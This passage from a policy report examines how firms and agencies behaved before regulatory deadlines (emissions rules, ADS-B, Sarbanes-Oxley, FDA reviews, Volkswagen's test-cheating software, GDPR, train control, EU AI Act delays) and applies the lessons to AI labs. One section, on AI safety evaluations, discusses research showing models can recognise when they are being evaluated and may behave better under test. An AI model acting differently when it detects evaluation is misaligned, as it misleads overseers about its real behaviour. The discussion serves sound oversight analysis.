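A deadline alone does not explain this progress, because another deadline for the same companies had a very different result. In 1970 the government's road safety agency required cars to protect front-seat passengers automatically from 1 July 1973, which at the time meant airbags. General Motors tested them in 1,000 Chevrolets, then sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. No carmaker made them standard across its American range until Chrysler did in 1988. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the difference to how the two agencies carried out the rules. The safety agency could postpone its own date, whereas any long delay to the emission limits needed an act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso doubt that this is the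 whole explanation. They argue that it assumes a workable airbag existed in 1973, and that a first version on sale is weak evidence of how hard it was for carmakers and suppliers to develop the complete system together.

### ADS-B: ten years' notice and a late rush

ADS-B Out equipment broadcasts an aircraft's position to air traffic controllers and other aircraft. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled that aircraft would need it to fly in most controlled American airspace from 1 January 2020. That date never moved, unlike a deadline for safety equipment on American railroads.

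The number of aircraft equipped with ADS-B reached 10,000 in late February 2015, about halfway through the lead time (General Aviation News, 2015). The FAA expected that between 100,000 and 160,000 general aviation (private and business) aircraft would need the equipment. The head of the manufacturers' trade association advised owners to act before the queues for installation grew long, according to Aviation Today's *ADS-B Equipage Reaches 10,000* (2015). Most did not, and with 38 months left, only about 20,000 of an estimated 120,000 general aviation aircraft were ready. Repair shops expected to run short of floor space and technicians in 2018 and 2019, according to Plane & Pilot's *Post-Halloween Scare*, which also reported the 20,000 figure.

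The table continues the count with figures from General Aviation News' *Is your plane ADS-B equipped* (2018), Aviation Today (2019) and General Aviation News' *Almost 80,000 GA aircraft ADS-B equipped* (2019). The two middle rows leave out helicopters, but the last may include them, which would slightly exaggerate the final increase.

| Date | Months left | General aviation aircraft equipped | Average added per month since the previous row |
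|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 38 | About 20,000 | – |
| 1 August 2018 | 17 | 44,058 | 1,150 |
| 1 April 2019 | 9 | 56,248 | 1,520 |
| 1 December 2019 | 1 | 79,214 | 2,870 |

Installation was almost twice as fast in the eight months to December 2019 as in the eight months before. In the second half of October, owners equipped 2,685 piston-engined aircraft, according to the FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019). The airlines also left much of the work until late, although they had far more at stake than private pilots. Between 1 April and 1 November 2019, the share of aircraft with working equipment rose from 72% to 95% in the main airlines' fleets and from 36% to 48% among piston-engined private aircraft.

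These percentages make owners look less prepared than they were, because many small aircraft seldom enter the airspace concerned and did not need the equipment. In November 2018, General Aviation News' *Half of U.S. aircraft fleet will miss ADS-B deadline* (2018) reported a projection that only 46.2% of the American fleet would be ready, a figure that seems to include aircraft that did not need the equipment. A year later, the FAA expected about 90% of the general aviation aircraft that regularly needed access to be equipped in time. It still predicted that 2,400 to 6,600 of the 44,000 daily flights in that airspace would lack the equipment on 2 January 2020.

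The government offered owners rebates to encourage them to do the work earlier, first from September 2016 and again from October 2018, and issued about 20,000 rebate reservations. Its publicity plan for November 2019 also included a social media item called "How late can you wait?"

Aviation Today reported that the FAA classified 4,006 of the installations in place by April 2019, or about 7%, as not fully compliant. Starting early did not guarantee a good installation, but these owners had acted at least nine months before the deadline, which left time for repairs.

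The FAA was late with some of its own work too. In April 2019 it announced how controllers would treat aircraft without the equipment, but the website where pilots of those aircraft could request permission to fly was not due until December. The agency had drafted changes to its table of sanctions but had not yet reviewed them internally. An owner deciding in mid-2019 whether to risk missing the deadline could not know exactly what the consequences would be.

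Owners kept installing the equipment after the deadline. NBAA (2020), the business aviation association, reported that the FAA had identified another 21,175 equipped aircraft by June 2020. That is about 4,000 a month, a faster rate than in the final year before the deadline. Some of these aircraft may have had the equipment in December and been counted later. Others probably belonged to owners who flew in the restricted airspace only occasionally and did not feel the need for the equipment until the rule took effect.

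### Sarbanes-Oxley: the first companies paid the most

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Managers must assess whether the controls work, and an outside auditor must report on that assessment.

Larger companies have had both duties since 2004. Their costs were significantly higher than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had projected when it wrote the rules, according to *SEC Begins Small Business Cost Benefit Study Of Section 404*, a law firm's notice. In June 2007, about three years after those companies first had to comply, the SEC issued new guidance to help managers concentrate on the controls that mattered most. Regulators also adopted a revised auditing standard, and the two changes were meant to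 make the reviews cheaper, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Approves SOX 404(b) Extension for Small Companies*.

In 2011 the SEC's staff found that the auditor's part of the work had become cheaper in recent years, and advised against exempting more companies from it, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). Companies gained experience over the same years in which the rules became easier, so it is hard to say how much of the saving came from each.

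The smallest companies never had to provide the auditor's report, so they never learned how much lead time it would take. The SEC postponed the requirement several times. CFO's *SEC Delays 404(b) Compliance for Small Biz* (2008) reports that in June 2008 the SEC moved it to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2009, so that it could first study whether the new guidance had reduced costs. Congress then exempted the smallest companies permanently in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The same act ordered a study of how to reduce the burden on companies worth between $75 million and $250 million, according to Posner (2011), in *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*.

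A small company that hired an auditor in 2004 to prepare would have paid the highest price for a report that the law never required of it. Under the decision rule from the previous section, waiting was the better choice, because the requirement was likely to change and early work was worth little if it went away. Large companies could not wait, and regulators used the experience from the audits those companies paid for to work out a cheaper way to do them.

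### Why the same amount of notice can be enough or too little

Whether extra time was useful depended mostly on the state of the technology. Carmakers in 1971 did not know how to build a car that would pass, but each year of research brought them closer, so an extra year meant more cars that worked. Suitable ADS-B equipment was on sale by 2015 at the latest, and an aircraft owner who waited until 2019 needed only a place in a repair shop. Extending that deadline from ten years to twelve would probably have delayed the rush by two years.

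Capacity matters most when everybody needs the same outside help at once, and a single date for a whole industry makes such a queue more likely. The catalyst makers had to go from almost no production to ten million units in a year, and carmakers could not make up for a shortage by working harder. Ruckelshaus responded by requiring converters in one state first. The FAA relied on warnings and rebates, which left repair shops busiest in the final months.

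Carmakers also had the advantage of knowing in 1971, three years before the first 1975 models, which emissions limits they had to meet and how the EPA would measure them. Even so, much of the data they submitted in 1972 came from other test procedures, and the agency had to convert it. Some of the conditions for passing came later. Lead in gasoline ruins catalytic converters, and the EPA didn't issue its rule on unleaded fuel until the winter of 1972–73. Large companies under Sarbanes-Oxley had less information to plan with, because the guidance that made the work manageable came after the effective date. More notice before 2004 might not have helped them much without earlier guidance.

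### What carries over to AI labs

The emission limits most resemble the EU's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk by state-of-the-art methods, because both require some research. The experience of the 1970s suggests that companies may start such research early if they believe the date will hold, but that regulators will struggle to predict how much progress they will make. AI models change faster than cars did. American carmakers in the 1970s planned their models over five to seven years, and Ford needed between 44 and 60 months for a major design change, as Chen and colleagues report. A company that missed the start of tooling had to wait at least another model year. A lab can put a new safeguard into its next model a few months later, so it should need less lead time for changes to the model itself. A short postponement would also be less likely to leave the best-prepared company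 stuck with an expensive design.

The same speed makes it harder to settle the test early. The EPA could fix a procedure in 1971 for cars built in 1974 because their exhaust would contain the same gases as that of earlier cars. A test for dangerous capabilities written three years before a deadline would apply to models that nobody had seen when the test was written. The EU's Code of Practice came out too late for labs to plan around, but a code published three years earlier would probably have specified the wrong tests.

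SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework is closer to ADS-B. Labs already knew how to write such documents, the work takes weeks or months, and a company loses little by finishing just before the date. Anthropic's compliance plan made the news only shortly before the law took effect, which fits this pattern, although the publication date doesn't show when drafting began. A handful of large labs won't create a queue of 100,000 customers, but several could still want the same few outside evaluators in the same month.

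The Illinois audit requirement has the most in common with Sarbanes-Oxley. The first audits will be expensive if auditors and labs have to work out what to check as they go. An accounting control may stay the same for years, so a company can reuse much of one year's work in the next. A lab that releases several models between two audits can reuse its record-keeping and access controls, but it will have to produce new evidence about each model. Its audit costs may therefore fall more slowly after the first year than they did for companies first audited under Sarbanes-Oxley in 2004.

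## When have deadlines led to rushed or false compliance?

A company running out of time before a legal deadline can miss it, rush the remaining work, or make unfinished work look finished. Volkswagen wrote software to cheat an American emissions test. Navistar, a truck maker, spent about $700 million on an engine technology that never met the emissions limit. Websites published new privacy notices just before Europe's data protection law began to apply, but cut back their use of outside vendors for only a few months. The best measurements of rushed work come from American drug reviews, although researchers still disagree about whether rushing made drugs less safe.

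### Drug approvals just before a deadline

American drug reviewers have worked to deadlines since 1992. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviews, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. Priority drugs, which treat conditions without a satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing drugs, have a six-month deadline. The deadline for other drugs was twelve months at first and ten months after 1997. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its target.

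These deadlines bind the regulator rather than the drug company, so the studies measure how well people check a product under time pressure, not how well they build one. Checking and building are less separate at a frontier lab, which usually runs the safety tests on its own models.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. The table gives some of the results for 550 non-priority drugs, as multiples of a common baseline rate.

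| Month of review | Before 1992, no deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress shortened the deadline, the peak in approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. Priority drugs show the same pattern. A pending application was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

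It is harder to establish whether the approvals in the peak were worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) originally reported that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the manufacturer withdrew the drug for safety reasons or that it received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but replied that the agency's records had also missed many. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

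The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers hurried the last stage, when they settle the label and the plan for managing the drug's risks.

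Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues report that their result held when they compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs at the same stage of review before 1992. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected both. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer but also had better records.

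Two follow-ups in 2017 reached opposite conclusions. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings ...* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. It found no link between these outcomes and the timing of the review, but with so few events it could have missed a moderate effect.

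*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) also counted less serious events, by including the FDA's safety communications. It found 123 events among 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Those reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half as many events as the rest, so a short review was not harmful in itself, perhaps because reviewers can review straightforward drugs quickly.

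*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This counts against a large effect on drug safety overall. Drugs approved closest to the deadline could still have been less safe, because the law also paid for more reviewers, who may have offset the harm by doing better work on other drugs.

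*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids the problem of difficult drugs by studying a different kind of deadline, the end of the calendar year, which is unrelated to how long an application has been under review. No regulator in the data had a formal target for December, yet 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere fell in that month, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs.

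The difference grew in years when a larger share of approvals came in December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel or that companies timed their applications to get an easier review. Their result supports the view that reviewers work less carefully when they rush. They estimate that the extra adverse effects caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

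Deadlines clearly bunch decisions together, then, and probably make some of them worse, although the size of the second effect is uncertain.

### Volkswagen: software that recognized the test

Volkswagen's engineers responded to an emission limit with fraud. According to the Justice Department's summary of the facts filed with the court, in 2006 they began designing a diesel engine for American cars that the company would advertise as "clean diesel". The engine had to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides that would take effect by the 2007 model year. The engineers realized they could not design one that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers.

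Volkswagen engineers wrote software that could tell an official test from ordinary driving. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. When the software detected a test, it ran the engine in a mode that met the emissions limits. On the road it switched to another mode, in which nitrogen oxide emissions sometimes exceeded 40 times the American limit, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom.

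Some engineers objected. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to when it pleaded guilty in 2017, a supervisor heard their concerns in late 2006, decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen* page, the engineering contractor IAV also knew that the cars failed the standards and worked with Volkswagen to design, test and install the software. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty.

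Volkswagen admitted to lying to regulators and customers, importing cars with false statements about their emissions, and destroying documents, according to the Justice Department. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over about 600,000 vehicles, PBS reported. Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests had worked for years because regulators relied mainly on a laboratory test whose details the company could predict. The cars' real emissions became known after researchers at West Virginia University measured them on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014.

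The EPA had published the stricter standards in February 2000, about six years before the engineers began work on the engine, so a short lead time does not explain this case. Volkswagen could also have postponed the launch, since the law did not require it to sell diesel cars in America. But management did not want to give up the launch because diesel was an important strategic goal, and engineers who reported that the engine wasn't ready would have put that goal at risk.

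A later effective date would have let Volkswagen sell the same engine legally for a while. It would have prevented the fraud only if the engineers had used the extra time to find an affordable way to meet the standard.

### Navistar: nine years spent on the wrong technology

In 2001 the EPA limited the nitrogen oxides from new heavy truck engines to 0.20 grams per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work. The limit applied in full from 2010, so manufacturers had nine years to develop the technology. Navistar, whose predecessor International Harvester had challenged the EPA's emission limits in court in the 1970s, relied only on exhaust gas recirculation, which cools part of the exhaust and returns it to the engine. Its main competitors used selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust with a chemical before it leaves the truck.

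Navistar's method offered real advantages if it worked, and the company's staff spent tens of thousands of hours on it. The SEC (2016) alleged in a complaint against Daniel Ustian, Navistar's former chief executive, that he had the company prepare no alternative. Ustian told a conference in September 2009, less than four months before the limit took effect, "Plan B is we're going to make Plan A work."

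On 1 January 2010, Navistar's competitors had certified engines, but Navistar had not applied to certify a heavy engine at the new limit. It could keep selling trucks only by using emission credits it had earned earlier for selling engines cleaner than the law required. It could no longer earn credits from engines above the limit, so it had to finish the new engine before its credits ran out.

According to the SEC, Navistar's engineers had told Ustian by late 2010 that a competitive engine would not be ready for production until at least the end of 2012. The company applied for certification three times in 2011 and 2012. The SEC alleged that Ustian knew Navistar could never sell the engine in the first application, because its fuel economy and performance were too poor, but submitted the application to convince investors that the company was making progress. Competitors were by then publicly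 suggesting that the technology would fail, according to a text on the case at NYU Law. Navistar settled with the SEC for $7.5 million without admitting or denying the charges.

In January 2012 the EPA gave Navistar another option by allowing manufacturers to sell engines above the limit if they paid a penalty on each one. Competitors that had met the limit sued, and in June the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) because the agency had skipped the required public consultation. The next month Navistar announced that it would adopt its competitors' technology. Its share price fell sharply, and Ustian resigned soon afterwards.

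A fixed date makes a wrong early choice harder to correct because it limits how late a company can change course and still comply on time. Suppose a manufacturer needs three years to switch technologies. To be ready by January 2010, it has to decide by January 2007, and anything it learns later comes too late. Meanwhile, each year of work on the original method makes it look closer to success and the alternative look more wasteful. A company can protect itself by funding a small project on the alternative until it knows which method works, but a manager under pressure to finish on time may see that project as a distraction.

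Credits kept Navistar in business for two and a half years after the effective date, which softened the penalty for its mistake but also let management put off the decision to switch. Postponing the date for everyone would have been worse for competitors, who had paid for the right technology and would have lost their advantage. The D.C. Circuit had raised the same concern about Ford in 1973.

The date also led to a 2015 lawsuit in which the EPA accused Navistar of putting thousands of noncompliant engines into its 2010 trucks. The case depended on whether the engines had been "fully assembled" in 2009, when the older limit still applied, according to FleetOwner's *Navistar used noncompliant engines in 2010, EPA claims* (2015). Navistar denied the allegation and faced a possible penalty of $300 million.

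### The GDPR: new documents and a temporary change in practice

The requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are less definite than an emissions test, which an engine either passes or fails. The GDPR requires, among other things, "appropriate" security and a lawful reason for every use of personal data, so a company can be partly compliant for years. It became law in May 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018, and regulators could impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover from that day.

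Many companies were not ready for the GDPR despite two years' notice. *The Race to GDPR* (2018), a Ponemon Institute survey of about 1,000 American and European companies shortly before the GDPR took effect, found that only about half expected to comply on time. In TrustArc's *GDPR Compliance Status*, published that July, 20% of 600 professionals believed their company was compliant, 53% said the work was under way, and 27% said it had not started. TrustArc sells privacy software and benefits if companies feel unprepared, but the respondents had little reason to understate their own employers' compliance.

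Public documents were in much better shape. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,579 sites in all, from December 2017 to October 2018. Among sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the effective date. The share of sites with a policy reached 84.5%. The share with a cookie notice rose from about 46% in January to 62% by the end of May. Changes slowed noticeably after May.

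A website can post a cookie notice on time and still not give visitors a real choice. Degeling and colleagues found that many common cookie notices could not offer one for technical reasons. For example, a website cannot delete another company's cookies, so it needs that company's cooperation to honor a refusal. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested 560 websites and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. On 27 sites, the banner recorded consent even after the visitor had refused. Some of these failures may have been programming errors.

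In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. One week after it did, websites' use of these vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which increased market concentration by 17% and raised the relative shares of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, both the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared in the data as a whole.

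A website can remove or restore a vendor in minutes, so a cautious company could cut its exposure for the first few weeks and then see what regulators did. Some of the recovery in vendor use may have been legitimate, as vendors rewrote their contracts and websites began to collect consent properly. The exception was advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. The reduction lasted there, and continued checking seems to have preserved a change that the date alone produced only briefly.

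### Which conditions apply to AI safety evaluations?

Companies are more likely to fake compliance when they can predict the test, are unwilling to move a launch, and know that nobody checks the product outside the test. All three were true at Volkswagen. Websites under the GDPR had no product launch to protect, but regulators could see a site's notice far more easily than what happened to its data. How far AI labs meet these conditions depends on the duty.

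The EU AI Act does not prescribe one standard test for dangerous capabilities, so a lab cannot tune a model to a known official procedure as Volkswagen tuned its engines. However, the lab chooses and runs most of the tests itself, and it can stop testing once it gets a reassuring result.

A model may also recognize a test without anyone having programmed it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the lab may publish a misleading result in good faith. Unlike at Volkswagen, no one at the lab would know of a deception to confess or report. A hurried team is also less likely to check whether the model recognized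 the test.

Launch pressure probably matters more for AI labs than the calendar dates in the laws. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require reports on a new model by its release, so a lab that is running late can legally delay the release, but rivals' launches put pressure on it not to. Testers need a nearly finished model, so testing comes at the end of the schedule, when earlier delays have used up the spare time. The drug studies suggest that work in this last stage suffers most, and this is when an AI lab's staff decide which safeguards a model needs and what to tell users about its risks.

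SB 53 gives labs less reason to lie than the American emission limits gave Volkswagen. A lab can leave out of its framework anything it might not have ready, so the more likely problem is a framework that is accurate but undemanding. Compliance documents are therefore better evidence of what labs are willing to promise than of how safe their models are. The EU's rules leave less room for undemanding promises, because the Commission can find an evaluation inadequate even if the lab did exactly what it promised.

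Outside checking of labs is improving but uneven. The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. SB 53 does not require labs to use outside evaluators. Once a lab releases a model, independent researchers can test it in ordinary use, much as the West Virginia team tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. They cannot test a model that the lab uses only internally, or the controls that protect its weights from theft, so the public mostly has to rely on the lab's description of these until an auditor, a regulator or an employee checks it.

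## What happens when a date is postponed or older products are exempt?

When companies are about to miss a legal date, lawmakers sometimes postpone it or exempt products already on the market. American railroads got five extra years to install an automatic braking system, and most of them used nearly all of that time. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI nine days before the first of them would have applied. Exemptions cause a different problem, because they reward companies for getting products onto the market before the date. American trucking companies seem to have bought thousands of trucks early to avoid a 2007 engine standard.

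### Positive train control: a deadline that moved twice

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015 on lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carried certain toxic chemicals. Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed, and brakes the train if the crew misses a signal or goes too fast.

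Seven years was too short for most railroads. *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, explains that the system had more than 20 major components and that nobody had designed them to work together in this way. A railroad's equipment also had to work with that of every other company whose trains used its track, which for one large freight railroad meant 260 companies. Only two vendors made the central servers, and the final version that the largest railroads had expected in 2014 was still in testing in September 2015. Some railroads tried to save time by installing hardware before the software was ready, and one small railroad reported thousands of defects when it tested its system.

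The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, was also slow. It took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans and about seven months to review the first safety plan. A safety plan can exceed 5,000 pages, and the agency had 13 people for technical support.

Of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed in 2015, 20 expected to finish one to five years late and three could not give a date. Five expected to meet the deadline on their own tracks, and one had an exemption. Four of those five had avoided the system that the largest freight railroads were developing together. METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reported that railroads had warned Congress they would probably have to stop traffic on major lines unless it moved the deadline. On 29 October 2015, 63 days before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018.

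Congress attached conditions to any further delay. A railroad could have until the end of 2020 only if, by the end of 2018, it had installed all its hardware, acquired its radio frequencies, trained its staff and started advanced testing. It also had to submit a new schedule and certify that it would comply. The FRA could accept an alternative to advanced testing from commuter railroads (Fleming 2018, *Positive Train Control*).

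The table shows how much of the required track had a working system. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Transportation, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Progress on Positive Train Control Implementation* (2017), Insurance Journal (2018), the Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Publishes Railroads' 2018 Quarter 4 PTC Data* (2019) and the Federal Railroad Administration (2020).

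| Date | Freight railroads | Passenger railroads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2016 | 9% | 22% |
| 31 December 2016 | 16% | 24% |
| Reported 1 March 2018 | 45% | 24% |
| 31 December 2018 | 83% | 30% |
| 29 December 2020 | 100% | 100% |

Railroads had the system running on 10,163 miles after eight years and on 45,933 miles only two years later (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019). These figures understate the early work, because a mile counts only when everything on it works. By the end of 2014, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011. The 2015 date therefore led to a lot of installation work, even though most railroads could not meet it.

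Passenger railroads made much less progress after the first extension. At the end of 2016, 17 railroads, most of them commuter lines, had installed less than half of their hardware. In summer 2017, the Federal Railroad Administration took enforcement action against 14 railroads that had missed the installation milestones in their own plans or reported late, according to its *Railroads' Progress Toward Implementation of Positive Train Control Systems* (2018). Fleming found that 14 of 29 commuter railroads planned to start field testing less than a year before the 2018 deadline, although the agency estimated that this testing took at least a year.

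Railroads did what the conditions required by the end of 2018 and left most of the rest for later. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018) reported that about half were still installing equipment that June, and that 32 of 40 expected an extension for themselves or for the owner of the track they used. Six months later, every railroad had installed its hardware, but only four had finished all the work. Twelve commuter and smaller freight railroads had planned to qualify through early testing, which delayed the slowest tests until 2019 and later.

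At the end of 2019, still only four railroads had finished. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2019) reported that nearly all the others planned to finish in the last quarter of 2020. Five of the railroads interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) had already shortened the time planned for their remaining tasks. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles. The federal government had contributed about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

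Being nearly ready in 2015 did not guarantee an early finish. Metrolink in Southern California, Portland & Western in Oregon, and Caltrain near San Francisco had all expected to meet the original date. Metrolink and Portland & Western were among the four railroads that finished by the end of 2018, but in April of that year Caltrain was on the regulator's list of 15 railroads that had installed less than 80% of their hardware.

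Insurance Journal reported that, while railroads were using the extra time after the original 2015 date, there were deadly crashes in Washington State and South Carolina that federal investigators said the system could have prevented. Keeping the original date would not necessarily have saved those passengers, since the equipment was not ready and the likely alternative was to stop the trains. Earlier checks might have helped more. The 2008 law required a plan by April 2010 but no working equipment before the end of 2015, and GAO found that the railroads' annual reports gave the regulator too little information about where each railroad was stuck.

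### The EU's choice between a fixed and a conditional date

The EU faced a similar problem with its rules for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The AI Act originally applied the rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. But the harmonised standards that companies were waiting for were late. European standards bodies write these technical specifications, which give companies a recognized way to comply.

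On 19 November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support for companies. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the rules would have applied to listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, and to products after twelve months. If the Commission took too long, the rules would have applied anyway, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Had it confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, for example, an employer's screening software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, three months before the December deadline.

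A conditional date guarantees companies some time to prepare after they learn what the rules mean in practice. A six-month minimum would have spared labs the 23-day rush after the final Code of Practice came out in July 2025. SME United, which represents small businesses, supported linking the date to the standards for this reason. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were ready.

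The main objection was that nobody could plan around an uncertain start date. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that the Parliament's committees rejected the mechanism by 101 votes to 9 on 18 March 2026 because it created unacceptable uncertainty. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that members wanted predictability and legal certainty. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*, from a company that sells compliance training, describes the risk as a legal trap in which the trigger for the obligations can move. Companies' experts also help write European standards, so a conditional date could have given those experts a reason to work slowly, although the backstop limited what they could gain.

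A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, also wanted fixed dates. The final law uses the two backstop dates from the Commission's proposal, so companies got both certainty and the latest start the Commission had been willing to accept. This helps explain why CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for these dates. People who wanted the protections sooner lost the chance that early standards would make the rules apply earlier.

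Fixed dates don't ensure the standards will be ready. Under Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, the Commission should have support in place "in due time", but the rules will apply whether or not it does. The same law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale. If it uses all that time, providers of systems for listed uses will have 91 days to apply the guidance.

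Recital 40 also attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies. It adds that keeping the original date would have put the rules' effective start at risk and could have raised costs significantly. Governments were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Niestadt reports that the Commission's consultations still found delays. Although a company that misses its date risks a fine, the governments' missed deadline became an argument for giving companies more time.

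### Who gained from the EU's delay

For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies had to prepare for a date that was still law but would probably move. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

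By mid-March, both the Parliament's committees and the Council had backed a delay. Under the decision rule on waiting, a company whose remaining work was useful only for complying with these rules then had a good reason to stop. But if the negotiations had failed, it would have had less than five months to finish. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE wanted lawmakers to settle the timeline first, so that they could debate the substance of the Act without artificial time pressure. Agreeing on the pause quickly would also have helped companies by ending the uncertainty months earlier.

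There is little evidence on how many companies had prepared and how many had waited. The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, which implies that much of the work remained. However, this was a forecast of avoided costs, not a count of what companies had already spent, and Niestadt notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment. Companies that had already documented and tested their systems got none of these savings.

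The EU postponed the high-risk rules for everybody without asking for evidence of progress. It could have been less generous to companies that had done nothing by setting a condition, as Congress did when it required railroads to install their hardware before they could get the last two years of their delay. That condition produced a burst of work in late 2018. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit worried about punishing the best-prepared carmaker. That concern is weaker here, because good records and testing remain useful, whereas a car built for a stricter limit was harder to sell.

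### Dates that stayed, and one that the delay added

The amendment did not move the dates for general-purpose models. The reasons for postponement in recital 40 fit these models poorly. Labs already had the Code of Practice to work from, and they answer to the Commission's AI Office, so delays by national authorities made little difference to them. A lab that guessed in November 2025 that the whole AI Act would slip would have been wrong about the general-purpose model dates, which mattered most to it.

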